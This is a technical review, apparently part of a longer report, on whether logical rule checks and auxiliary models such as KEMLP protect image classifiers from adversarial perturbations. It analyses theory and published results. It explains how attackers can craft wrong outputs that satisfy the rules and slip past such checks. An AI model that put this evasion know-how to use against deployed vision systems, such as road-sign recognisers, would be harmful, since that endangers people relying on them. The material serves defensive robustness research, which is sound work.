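# Do logical consistency checks on neural network outputs defend against adversarial perturbations?

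## Adversarial perturbations and rule checks on a network's outputs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers do about as well as people on ordinary photographs, but far worse on photographs with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a network predict wrongly. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) recounts the classic case, in which researchers added faint noise to a picture of a truck. The network AlexNet then labelled it an ostrich with high confidence, although the picture looked unchanged to the human eye.

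A rule check tests whether a network's predictions jointly satisfy stated logical rules, such as "a cat is an animal" or "a stop sign is an octagon". If a network labels a picture "ostrich" but also reports wheels and a windscreen, its predictions contradict each other because ostriches have no wheels, and a few lines of code can detect the contradiction. Mumuni and Mumuni argue that the usual defences, which rely on more or better training data, "lack the reasoning ability to detect illogical predictions", and that prior knowledge can fill the gap. However, an attacker who can choose one wrong prediction may be able to choose several that fit together. This would produce a consistent wrong output, meaning a set of predictions that satisfies every rule but is still false.

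### The attacker's problem

Researchers mostly study a precise version of the attack, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state as follows. Take an input x with correct class c. The attacker looks for a change δ such that the network's top class for x + δ is no longer c, subject to

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and the subscript p indicates the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value, but only slightly. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so an ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels. The most common setting is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard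 dataset of tiny colour images in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 values, and the attacker may change each by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Finding a good δ is routine for someone who has the network's parameters. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, which measures how the error changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The attacker nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats, often a few dozen times.

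Researchers still debate why such tiny steps suffice. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric hypothesis. They sampled the region of image space that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and estimated that it extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class span about 10. A region that large passes close to nearly every image, so a small change to a picture of a truck can move it into the "cat" region. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, though the most robust network's region still spanned about 250 dimensions. This correlation does not rule out other explanations.

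The perturbation budget is a convention that real attackers need not follow. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels by a large amount. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Staying within the budget therefore makes for an easy test that any robust defence should pass, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness.

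The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Vassilev, in a presentation for the institute, divides knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can at most query the system and see its answers. An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can still train a stand-in network on similar data and compute perturbations against it, and these often work on the target too.

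Papers use the terms "black-box" and "gray-box" loosely. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of rule checks on networks that give one picture several labels. It uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows the target's architecture and trains a substitute network, though such an attacker is usually classed as gray-box.

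An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defended system, including its rule check. Readers of this literature easily miss that an attacker can know every parameter of a classifier and still run a standard attack that ignores the check. Papers often report the outcome as a white-box result, but it only measures how well the check works against someone who isn't trying to evade it.

### How far the problem remains unsolved

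The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a system handles correctly. In principle, a picture counts as robustly classified only if no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Nobody can try them all, so evaluators run a battery of strong attacks and count the pictures on which every attack fails. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the resulting figure is an upper bound: a better attack can lower it, and nothing can raise it. (The alternative is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the result.)

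On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the top entry for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 classified 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% of pictures attacked within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its developers had used adversarial training, which means training on perturbed pictures, and had added 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list gets 94.78% of clean pictures right and 0.0% of attacked ones. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, but fell to 73.10% when evaluators ran a further attack with a workaround for one of the network's components, which shows that accuracy under a given set of attacks is only an upper bound on robustness.

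After more than a decade of effort, the best defence known still misclassifies about a fifth of the pictures in a toy dataset when they are altered in ways people barely notice, on top of the roughly 6% it gets wrong anyway. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) counts some 9,000 papers from that effort. Rando and colleagues call even this simple version of the problem "largely unsolved to this day". This lack of progress helps explain why people looked for help outside the training data.

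### How a rule becomes a number

A network returns scores between 0 and 1, so checking them against a true-or-false logical rule requires converting the rule into arithmetic. The usual tool is a triangular norm, or T-norm, a function that extends "and" to degrees of truth between true and false. Melacci and colleagues use the product T-norm, which multiplies the scores. If f_A is the network's score for class A, then "A and B" has the value f_A × f_B, and "not A" has the value 1 − f_A.

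Everything else follows from asking when a rule fails. "A implies B" fails in one situation only, when A holds and B does not, so its penalty is

f_A(1 − f_B).

The penalty is zero if the network gives A a score of 0 or B a score of 1, and it approaches 1 as A's score approaches 1 and B's approaches 0. Longer premises work the same way. "Whatever flies and lays eggs is a bird" has the penalty f_flies × f_eggs × (1 − f_bird). "A implies not B" fails when both hold, so its penalty is f_A × f_B. "At least one of these classes holds" fails when none does, so its penalty is the product of (1 − f) over all the classes.

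The violation score is the sum of the penalties and measures how far the predictions break the rules. A score of zero means they fully agree with the rules. Developers can give more weight to rules that matter more. If an input's score is above a threshold, the system rejects the input, meaning it refuses to act on it.

Melacci and colleagues explain their method with four classes (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and the four rules in the table below. Suppose a clean photograph of a motorbike scores cat 0.1, animal 0.1, motorbike 0.9 and vehicle 0.9. An attacker perturbs it to make the network classify it as a cat, and the scores become cat 0.9, animal 0.1, motorbike 0.1 and vehicle 0.9.

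| Rule | Penalty | Clean photograph | Perturbed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat implies animal | f_cat(1 − f_animal) | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Motorbike implies vehicle | f_motorbike(1 − f_vehicle) | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Vehicle implies not animal | f_vehicle × f_animal | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| At least one class holds | product of the four terms (1 − f) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
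| Violation score | sum | 0.278 | 0.918 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the system accepts the clean photograph and rejects the perturbed copy. Nearly all of the difference in penalty comes from the rule that every cat is an animal. The attacker raised the output for "cat" without changing the output for "animal", which incurs a penalty of 0.81 under that rule.

The clean photograph has a violation score above zero, even though its outputs satisfy all four rules when rounded to yes or no. Each output is a little short of certainty and the shortfalls add up, so the threshold cannot be zero and no single threshold suits every system. In the experiments of Melacci and colleagues, the average violation score on unperturbed test pictures ranged from 0.09 to 2.73, depending on the dataset, its rules and the training. Developers therefore set the threshold using clean data that the network has not trained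 on. Melacci and colleagues set theirs at the level that rejects 10% of such pictures.

The fourth rule, that at least one class must hold, catches an attack that the three implications miss, although it appears to add little in the table. An implication is true whenever its premise is false. Suppose the attacker stops aiming for "cat" and instead lowers all four scores to 0.1. The penalties from the three implications then total 0.19, which is less than the clean photograph scored. The image is rejected only because the fourth rule adds a penalty of 0.9⁴, or 0.656, bringing the total to 0.846. For this reason, Melacci and colleagues advise giving more weight to rules that push the network towards an answer.

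The violation score also varies smoothly with the network's outputs, and through them with the pixels, so anyone who knows the rules and the network can compute the score's gradient. This gradient is as useful to an attacker as it is to a developer who wants to train the network to respect the rules.

### What the rules do, and what they compare

A system can also use rules to correct outputs instead of rejecting them, by picking the combination of labels that best fits both the scores and the rules. KEMLP, a system for recognising stop signs and other road signs, works along these lines. Correction always yields an answer, which is an advantage where refusing to answer is dangerous, but the corrected answer may also be wrong. Alternatively, developers can use the rules only during training, by adding a weighted violation score to the error that the network learns to reduce. The finished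 network then runs without any check. This training encourages the network to obey the rules on pictures like those it has seen, but guarantees nothing about other pictures. When a study combines training and rejection, its headline result may be due more to one than the other, so the useful comparisons test each separately.

Checks also differ in where the evidence they compare comes from, and I expect this matters more than the wording of the rules. In the motorbike example, all four scores come from the same network and share almost all of its internal computation, so a perturbation that moves one score can move the others. A developer can publish only the main label and keep the other scores internal for the check, which hides them from a casual attacker but not from a white-box one.

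Other systems add auxiliary models that predict properties such as shape or colour, and compare these predictions with the main one. A stop sign, for example, should be classified as octagonal and red. The attacker then has to fool several networks but still needs to alter only one image, since they all process the same pixels. A context check tests whether the detected objects plausibly occur together, as a boat and a motorway usually do not. Developers mostly learn such regularities from data rather than writing them as rules, so an unusual but real scene can fail the test. A system can also compare a camera with a separate sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Changing the camera's pixels does not affect the lidar's reading, so an attacker who wants the two to agree on something false has to interfere with both.

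### What counts as success

A check that rejects every input also rejects every attack, so a result on attacked inputs means little without the false rejection rate, which is the share of clean inputs the check rejects at the same threshold. Rando and colleagues make the same point about language models, noting that a model that refuses all requests is perfectly safe but useless.

Even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10% of clean inputs and catches every attack, and one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of a thousand inputs, it will reject about a hundred harmless ones along with the single attack. The operator would soon be tempted to raise the threshold, which would also change the results on attacks.

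The accuracy lost to false rejections depends on how accurate the network was to begin with. On a set of animal photographs, one of Melacci and colleagues' networks classified 99.0% of clean pictures correctly without a rule check and 91.8% with one, because it would have classified nearly every rejected picture correctly. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred main classes, a better-tuned network's accuracy fell only from 59.4% to 57.4%.

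Like rule checks, other defences can reduce performance on clean data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. Bunzel complains that robustness papers rarely give this comparison. Because the datasets, networks and budgets differ, the figures do not show which kind of defence reduces clean performance less. However, an evaluation of a rule check that does not report its effect on clean data leaves out a drawback that other defences also have.

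Robust accuracy also depends on how rejected attacks are scored. For example, a system might accept and correctly classify 30 of 100 attacked pictures, reject 50, and accept and misclassify 20. Its robust accuracy is 80% if rejections count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 60% if only accepted pictures are counted. All three are defensible. Where a human reviews the rejected pictures, 80% is a fair description. A refusal is much less useful to a car that has to decide immediately whether to brake, and it may be all that an attacker needs if the goal is only to stop the car from working.

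Melacci and colleagues count a rejection as correct when the picture is under attack and as an error when it is clean, which can make a network appear more accurate under attack. Their better-tuned CIFAR-100 network, with its rule check, scored 57.4% on clean pictures and 66.1% on pictures perturbed by the Square attack, which relies only on queries to the network. Without the check, its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 57.2%. The 8.9-point difference between the two scores under attack comes from pictures that the network misclassified and the check rejected. Since the attack lowered accuracy so little, the network presumably misclassified most of those pictures even before they were perturbed.

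## Theory: which attacks a rule check can catch

A rule check adds a condition to the attacker's problem. Call the violation score of an input V and the rejection threshold τ. Against a bare network, the attacker needs a change δ within the budget that makes the top class wrong. Against a network with a rule check, the attacker needs a δ such that

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the top class of x + δ is not c, and V(x + δ) ≤ τ.

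An attack can go undetected exactly when some input within the perturbation budget produces an output that is wrong but consistent enough to pass the threshold.

### Consistent wrong outputs

In the motorbike example, the check caught the perturbed picture because the attacker had raised the score for "cat" and left "animal" at 0.1. A more careful attacker changes all four scores, setting cat and animal to 0.9 and motorbike and vehicle to 0.1. Each of the three implications then has a penalty of 0.09, and the rule that at least one class holds adds 0.008. The total is 0.278, the same as for the clean photograph of the motorbike, so no threshold separates the two pictures.

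Different weights or extra rules would not help. The check uses only the network's scores, and a photograph of a real cat could produce exactly these four scores. Any check that rejected the image misclassified as a cat would therefore also reject that photograph.

If each score is a yes or a no, four classes allow 16 outputs, and only four of them satisfy the rules: animal alone, cat and animal, vehicle alone, and motorbike and vehicle. For a picture of a motorbike, the rules exclude 12 of the 15 wrong outputs, so four times out of five the check would catch an attacker who picked a wrong output at random. An attacker who knows the rules can aim for one of the remaining three, which the check would miss.

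Some of those remaining outputs can be very close to the truth. For CIFAR-100, Melacci and colleagues take their rules from the dataset's hierarchy, which sorts the main classes into 20 broader groups. An attacker who changes a prediction from maple to oak can leave the "tree" score unchanged, because the hierarchy allows either class in that group. Changing the prediction from maple to bus requires changing the group scores too if the output is to satisfy the rules.

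For a given picture, let r be the distance to the nearest point with a wrong output, and R the distance to the nearest point whose wrong output also passes the check. R is never smaller than r. If the attacker's budget is below r, no attack works and the check is not needed. If the budget is R or more, an undetected attack exists. The check adds protection only for budgets from r up to R, and the width of that range depends more on the network than on the logic. When the scores share most of the network's computation, R may barely exceed r.

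An attack can also fail because a suitable point exists but is hard to find. This gives some protection against real attackers, who have limited time, but a better search method can remove it. There is also no obvious reason to expect the search to be hard, because the attacker can follow the gradient of the violation score. Showing that no suitable point exists takes a proof covering every perturbation within the budget, since a failed search may have missed one.

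### Switching off the premise

The penalty for violating a rule A ⇒ B is f_A(1 − f_B), which cannot exceed f_A. An attack therefore incurs almost no penalty when the rule's premise is false (f_A near 0). Melacci and colleagues point out this weakness themselves.

This matters most when the attacker wants the network to miss something. If the attacker lowers only the motorbike score of the clean motorbike picture, from 0.9 to 0.1, and leaves "vehicle" at 0.9, the violation score falls from 0.278 to 0.263. The attacked picture therefore counts as slightly more consistent than the original.

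Melacci and colleagues recommend giving extra weight to rules that demand a positive answer, which can help separate the hidden motorbike from the clean photograph. With a weight of ten on the rule that at least one class holds, the hidden motorbike scores 0.919 and the clean photograph 0.351. But a lorry is a vehicle and none of the other three things, so a clean photograph of a lorry could give the same four scores as the hidden motorbike, and the system would then reject it too.

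Rules that demand less are also easier for an attacker to satisfy. Melacci and colleagues also use PASCAL-Part, a dataset that labels both objects and their parts. One of their rules is that a motorbike implies a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle, so an attacker who wants the network to report a false motorbike needs to raise the score of only one of the four parts. With "motorbike" and "wheel" at 0.9 and the other parts at 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.07. If the rule required all four parts, the same scores would incur a penalty of about 0.90. But photographs often show a motorbike with its saddle or headlight out of view, so many clean pictures would violate the stricter rule.

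Rules that run in the opposite direction catch some of the attacks that the others miss. In PASCAL-Part, a handlebar implies a bicycle or a motorbike. An attacker who hides the motorbike but leaves "handlebar" at 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.73 if "bicycle" is at 0.1. The attacker then has to suppress the handlebar too, or make the network predict a bicycle.

### Pairing

A rule check catches an attack only if the attack makes the network's outputs break the rules, which is not guaranteed. The hope is that a network trained on the rules will break them on pictures unlike those it was trained on, including perturbed ones, so the check can detect them.

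Melacci and colleagues use the term "pairing" for the case where this hope fails. They compare the average violation score on the training data with the average on points spread uniformly around the data:

ζ = | average V around the data − average V on the data |.

The outputs are strongly paired when ζ is close to zero. The network then satisfies the rules about equally well on real pictures and on nearby points that are not real pictures, so the violation score no longer distinguishes them.

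Making a network follow a rule more closely can make checking that rule less effective at detecting attacks. As an extreme case, suppose a developer builds a network whose score for "animal" can never be lower than its score for "cat". The penalty f_cat(1 − f_animal) is then at most f_cat(1 − f_cat), which never exceeds 0.25. An attacker who raises "cat" to 0.9 also gets "animal" at 0.9 or above, so the rule that caught the original attack can't catch this one.

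Some training on the rules still helps. On the animal photographs, it cut one network's average violation score on clean test pictures from 0.38 to 0.09, which allows a lower threshold. But the check depends on a gap between clean and attacked scores, which training can widen or close. Melacci and colleagues use a penalty that can be traded off against accuracy, rather than strict constraints, partly because a penalty leaves the outputs less strongly paired.

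The ideal network for a rule check assigns a class only to images close to real examples of that class. Most perturbed images would then get no class, violating the rule that every image must have at least one. Ordinary networks are far from this ideal because they often give confident answers for images very unlike their training data.

Even a large ζ is weak evidence of security, because ζ compares averages, while an attacker needs only one point within the budget that has a wrong top class and a low violation score. Such a point can exist even if the network's outputs violate the rules almost everywhere else around the data.

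### A guarantee from many auxiliary models

Taking the other labels from separate models seems a natural way to avoid pairing. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for a design of this kind. The system, KEMLP, adds two types of auxiliary model to a main model. A permissive model detects something sufficient for the answer, such as the word STOP for a stop sign. A preventative model detects something necessary for the answer, such as an octagonal shape.

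KEMLP combines the outputs in a weighted vote. The main model always votes for or against "stop sign". A permissive model votes for "stop sign" when it detects its feature, and a preventative model votes against "stop sign" when its feature is missing. Otherwise, each abstains. Training sets the weights from data, giving more reliable models more influence.

Each auxiliary model has a truth rate α, the probability that it votes when its vote would be right, and a false rate ε_F, the probability that it votes when its vote would be wrong. For the octagon detector, α is the share of signs other than stop signs on which it reports no octagon, and ε_F is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon. Gürel and colleagues write the false rate as ε, but this report adds the subscript to distinguish it from the perturbation budget, which is unrelated.

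The theorem concerns a weighted accuracy, which averages the accuracy on clean and attacked inputs according to how common each is. It rests on several assumptions. Clean and attacked inputs come from two fixed distributions, and the weights are optimal for the mixture. Within each distribution, once the true label is given, the models make their errors independently. The weighted accuracy is then at least 1 minus an average of terms of the form

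exp(−2μ²/v²),

where μ is a lower bound on the expected margin of the vote in favour of the right answer, and v² limits how much the vote can vary.

A simplified case makes the result easier to read. Take n permissive and n preventative models with the same α and the same ε_F, and two equally common answers. Let the main model be right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one. Gürel and colleagues then state that

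weighted accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε_F)²).

With n = 10, α = 0.8 and ε_F = 0.3, the bound is 0.993, so twenty mediocre models can apparently outvote a main model that the attacker fully controls. The constant seems to make the bound slightly too high, since a direct count of the twenty votes gives 0.987 if a tie counts as an error. With the same values and without the main model's vote, the general theorem gives an error bound of exp(−n(α − ε_F)²), which guarantees only 0.918. In both versions, the error shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

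The accuracy bound depends on how much of the difference α − ε_F remains under attack. If an attack cuts the difference to 0.05, the lower bound on accuracy drops to 0.049, which is uninformative because guessing between two answers is right half the time. At that difference, restoring the bound to 0.993 would take a thousand models of each type.

These assumptions fit random faults better than deliberate attacks. If the attack distribution is fixed, so are the rates, and a developer can estimate them from examples. But a real attacker can wait until the developer has settled on the models and weights, then choose a perturbation to shrink α − ε_F. Rates measured under one attack are therefore a poor guide to the rates under another. The theorem also bounds an average over inputs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image.

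The assumption that the models err independently is the more doubtful one. All the models process the same pixels, and an attacker who has their parameters can attack them all at once by following the gradient of their summed losses. Suppose such an attack fools all twenty auxiliary models on 30% of pictures and none of them on the rest. Each model then has α = 0.7 and ε_F = 0.3, for which the formula gives 0.96. The actual accuracy on attacked pictures is 0.7, and it would stay at 0.7 with a thousand models, because they all fail on the same pictures. KEMLP improves measured accuracy under attacks on its main model, but such attacks do not test whether the models' errors are independent.

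### Attacks that fool many models at once

The attacker may not need every model's parameters, since perturbations computed against one network often fool another. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study such transfer when both sides have limited computing power. They call an attack transferable if a single procedure produces inputs that fool every defender below a certain size, meaning that each defender answers many of them wrongly and flags them about as often as ordinary inputs. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence that holds against every attacker below a certain size. In both cases, the winning side needs roughly the square of its opponents' resources.

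One of their constructions is a task on which consistency checks fail. Each input contains an encrypted bit and the same bit unencrypted. The correct label is the value of the encrypted bit, so a classifier can learn the task by copying the unencrypted one. The attacker sends inputs whose unencrypted bit is random. The two bits differ in half of these inputs, but a defender who cannot break the encryption cannot detect the mismatch and gets half of the labels wrong.

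Where a defence exists instead, the proof builds it partly from a consistency check. The defender publishes a classifier and also runs a second model. For each input, the defender privately tosses a coin. On one outcome, the defender flags the input if the second model flags it, and on the other, if the two models' labels disagree. Each input has only one correct label, so when the labels disagree, at least one is wrong.

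The guarantee is weak, however. For one choice of constants, Gluch and colleagues guarantee only that the error rate on the attacker's inputs is at most 54% or that the share of flagged inputs differs from normal by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their attackers may also submit any input, with no perturbation budget, so the results do not show that small perturbations can defeat a set of road-sign models. They do suggest that developers should demonstrate, rather than assume, that errors are independent for each task.

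### Detection and classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn a detector that is robust to perturbations of size up to ε into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. The result applies to every kind of rejection, including rule checks.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. A network with a rule check is therefore a detector, whatever its rules are. A detector is robust on an image if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, and either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbed version within the budget. A detector that rejects everything is not robust on any image.

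The new classifier takes a possibly perturbed input x̂ and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean picture x up to distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct by assumption. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted point, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different point first, but that point is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. Every point that the detector accepts within that distance has the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct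 half as many.

This classifier can't be run in practice on realistic problems because, for a deep network, the second step means searching a region with thousands of dimensions for an accepted point, and no efficient method is known. The reduction is still useful for judging whether a detection claim is plausible. It requires no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr cites evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If that is right, a claim to detect attacks at 8/255 deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify with the same accuracy at 4/255.

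Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. This detector also rejects every clean picture on which the classifier was not robust. Ignoring computation, the option to reject therefore lets a defence tolerate perturbations about twice as large. The best proven figures that Tramèr found, 39% for classification at 4/255 and 37% for detection at 8/255, closely match this. Limits that hold for all classifiers, however slow, also apply to detectors once the perturbation size is adjusted. For example, some tasks force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and adding a rule check would not remove it.

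Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another reportedly performed well on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap in another digit. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

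Papers often report a detector's error rates separately, so Tramèr adds them up. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean pictures, wrongly rejected up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacks. These rates total at most 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier at half the perturbation budget had a robust accuracy of 10%.

With its rule check, the better-tuned CIFAR-100 network of Melacci and colleagues scored higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. By Tramèr's definition, however, its robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean score of 57.4%, because a picture that the system rejects or misclassifies when clean does not count as robust.

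Rule checks have an advantage over many of the detectors that Tramèr surveyed, which relied on simple statistical tests of a network's internal features. The rules and extra labels add new information, which could produce a real advance. But if a rule check is robust to perturbations up to a given size, the same rules and labels can in theory be used to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations up to half that size. Anyone who reports very high detection rates should be prepared to defend the claim that such a classifier is possible.

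The theorem applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality. It therefore does not cover stickers when their size is measured in the usual way, by the number of adjoining pixels they cover. The theorem also counts every error within the attack budget, whether or not an attacker could find it, so it does not apply to a check that works only because errors are hard to find.

It also assumes that the developer fixes the system before the test inputs arrive. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives the whole batch of unlabelled, possibly perturbed test pictures before it chooses a model. If some classifier is correct on every point within 2ε of the clean data, learning from the batch without rejection handles perturbations of up to ε, and adding rejection raises this to 3ε. However, the learner may not find a suitable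 model, and the theoretical version is too slow to run.

A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense. Palumbo and colleagues compare this with an earlier best robust accuracy of 66.6% at the same perturbation limit. The reduction implies that a fairer comparison is with classifiers at 4/255, where Tramèr put the best at about 79%. Melacci and colleagues and Gürel and colleagues fix their models and rules in advance and check each input separately, so their rule checks cannot use the test batch as this defense does.

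## Experiments in which the attacker ignores the rules

The easiest way to test a rule check is to attack the main network with a standard method and see whether the rest of the system catches or repairs the mistake. The attacker doesn't know the rules, or at least doesn't try to satisfy them. The black-box attacks by Melacci and colleagues were of this kind, as were nearly all the attacks on the road-sign system KEMLP.

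These experiments measure only how often wrong outputs break the rules when the attacker isn't looking for wrong outputs that follow them.

### Road signs with border and content detectors

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on GTSRB, a public collection of pictures of German road signs. They kept 12 of its 43 sign types, which left 14,880 pictures for training and 3,888 for testing, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

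Each sign type has one preventative and one permissive rule. The preventative rule specifies the border the sign must have, such as an octagon for a stop sign. Six of the types, including stop and yield, have a unique border, so their permissive rules also use the border, and an octagon means a stop sign. The other six types share two borders between them, so their permissive rules use what is printed inside the border, such as the digits 50 or an arrow pointing left.

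Eighteen auxiliary models detect these features. Before a border detector runs, GrabCut, an older image-processing algorithm with no neural network, separates the sign from its background. The system then keeps only the border pixels for the detector. For the content detectors, the system keeps the inside of the sign and reduces it to an outline drawing.

This preprocessing may matter as much as the rules. The detectors are neural networks too, and 17 of the 18 have the same basic architecture as the main network. But they receive a cropped or redrawn picture, which probably removes much of the effect of a perturbation tuned to the main network. Gürel and colleagues show attacked pictures from which the system still extracts the border and the contents correctly.

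Gürel and colleagues also had to stop the main network from dominating the vote. It is right on almost every clean picture, so weights learned from clean data would let it overrule all the detectors. They therefore added training examples in which they randomly flipped the main network's output and left the detectors' outputs unchanged. These examples prepare KEMLP specifically for cases where the main network is wrong and the detectors still work.

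The share of flipped examples affects the results. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values and reported the best for each group of tests, which was 40% for stickers, 80% for white-box pixel attacks and 20% for natural corruptions. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the share this way, so the headline figures somewhat overstate how well the defense would work in practice. With the share fixed at 50%, KEMLP still outperformed the unaided networks across a set of 46 attacks and corruptions.

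### Stickers on forty stop signs

In the most striking result, KEMLP recognised 87.5% of stop signs with stickers on them, while the main network alone recognised 5%. Both recognised every unaltered sign. KEMLP always gives an answer, so its figures include no rejections.

The test used 40 pictures, and the number of correct answers rose from 2 to 35. That improvement is far too large to be chance, but KEMLP's exact accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%. Gürel and colleagues call this a physical attack, but they pasted the stickers onto the pictures digitally and did not include changes in viewpoint or surroundings.

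The KEMLP evaluation also reused sticker designs from a 2018 study that had attacked the same type of network, without redesigning them to fool an octagon detector. Stickers on the face of a sign leave its outline intact, and KEMLP discards the face before running its border detectors, so the defence is unusually well suited to this attack. An attacker who knew how the defence worked would presumably start by covering a corner of the octagon.

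A defence without rules did about equally well. One comparison network had trained on pictures containing five-pixel-wide squares of adversarial noise, to prepare it for stickers and patches. On its own it recognised 36 of the 40 altered signs and 38 of the 40 clean ones. When KEMLP used this network as its main model, it got all 40 right in both cases. The patch training was sensitive to the size of the squares, and a version with seven-pixel-wide squares recognised only 13 of the altered signs. With that version as its main model, KEMLP again recognised all 40.

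### Pixel attacks on the main network

Gürel and colleagues took 1,000 gradient steps per picture for the ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of their seven main networks, alone and inside KEMLP. Perturbation budgets are on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| System | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.38 | 67.31 | 43.13 | 13.50 | 3.63 |
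| Ordinary network in KEMLP | 98.28 | 85.39 | 71.76 | 48.89 | 26.13 |
| Adversarially trained at 8 | 93.72 | 84.21 | 71.76 | 43.16 | 13.01 |
| The same network in KEMLP | 96.79 | 92.08 | 81.58 | 59.18 | 30.61 |
| Adversarially trained at 32 | 74.74 | 70.24 | 65.61 | 56.22 | 29.04 |
| The same network in KEMLP | 91.46 | 88.58 | 83.23 | 72.02 | 41.90 |

At a budget of 8, KEMLP cut the ordinary network's error rate from 56.87% to 28.24%. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.1 percentage points, or about 43 of the 3,888 pictures. For networks that had lost clean accuracy through adversarial training, KEMLP restored much of it.

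At a budget of 8, the ordinary network with KEMLP and the adversarially trained network without it both happened to reach 71.76%. The adversarially trained network's result is stronger because the attacker had the gradient of the whole system. With KEMLP, the attacker had the gradient of only one of the 19 models. Gürel and colleagues call this a "white-box sensor attack", and the attacker does know every parameter of the main network, but the attack doesn't use the detectors or the rules.

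Perturbations aimed at the main network also seem to damage the detectors. If they left the detectors untouched, the detectors' votes would be as reliable at a budget of 32 as at a budget of 4, and KEMLP's accuracy should level off as the main network fails. Instead, it falls to 26.13%, either because the perturbation transfers to the detectors or because so much noise spoils the border and the outline drawing. This damage shrinks the difference between the detectors' truth rate and false rate, and the guarantee in the KEMLP theorem depends on that difference.

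Some wrong answers also break fewer rules than others. Speed limit signs for 20, 50 and 120 have the same border, so an attack that gets a 50 classified as a 120 doesn't break the border rule, and only the digit recogniser can detect the error. Gürel and colleagues don't break their results down by sign type, so we can't tell whether attacks succeed more often between signs that share a border.

The comparisons also leave unclear how much the rules contribute. All seven baselines are single networks, while KEMLP has 18 extra models that the attacker did not target. Eighteen extra networks that voted on the type of sign, with different preprocessing and no rules, might also have helped, because almost any additional model is useful when the attack targets only one. A baseline of this kind would have shown how much the rules add.

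### Copies of the main network and of the pipeline

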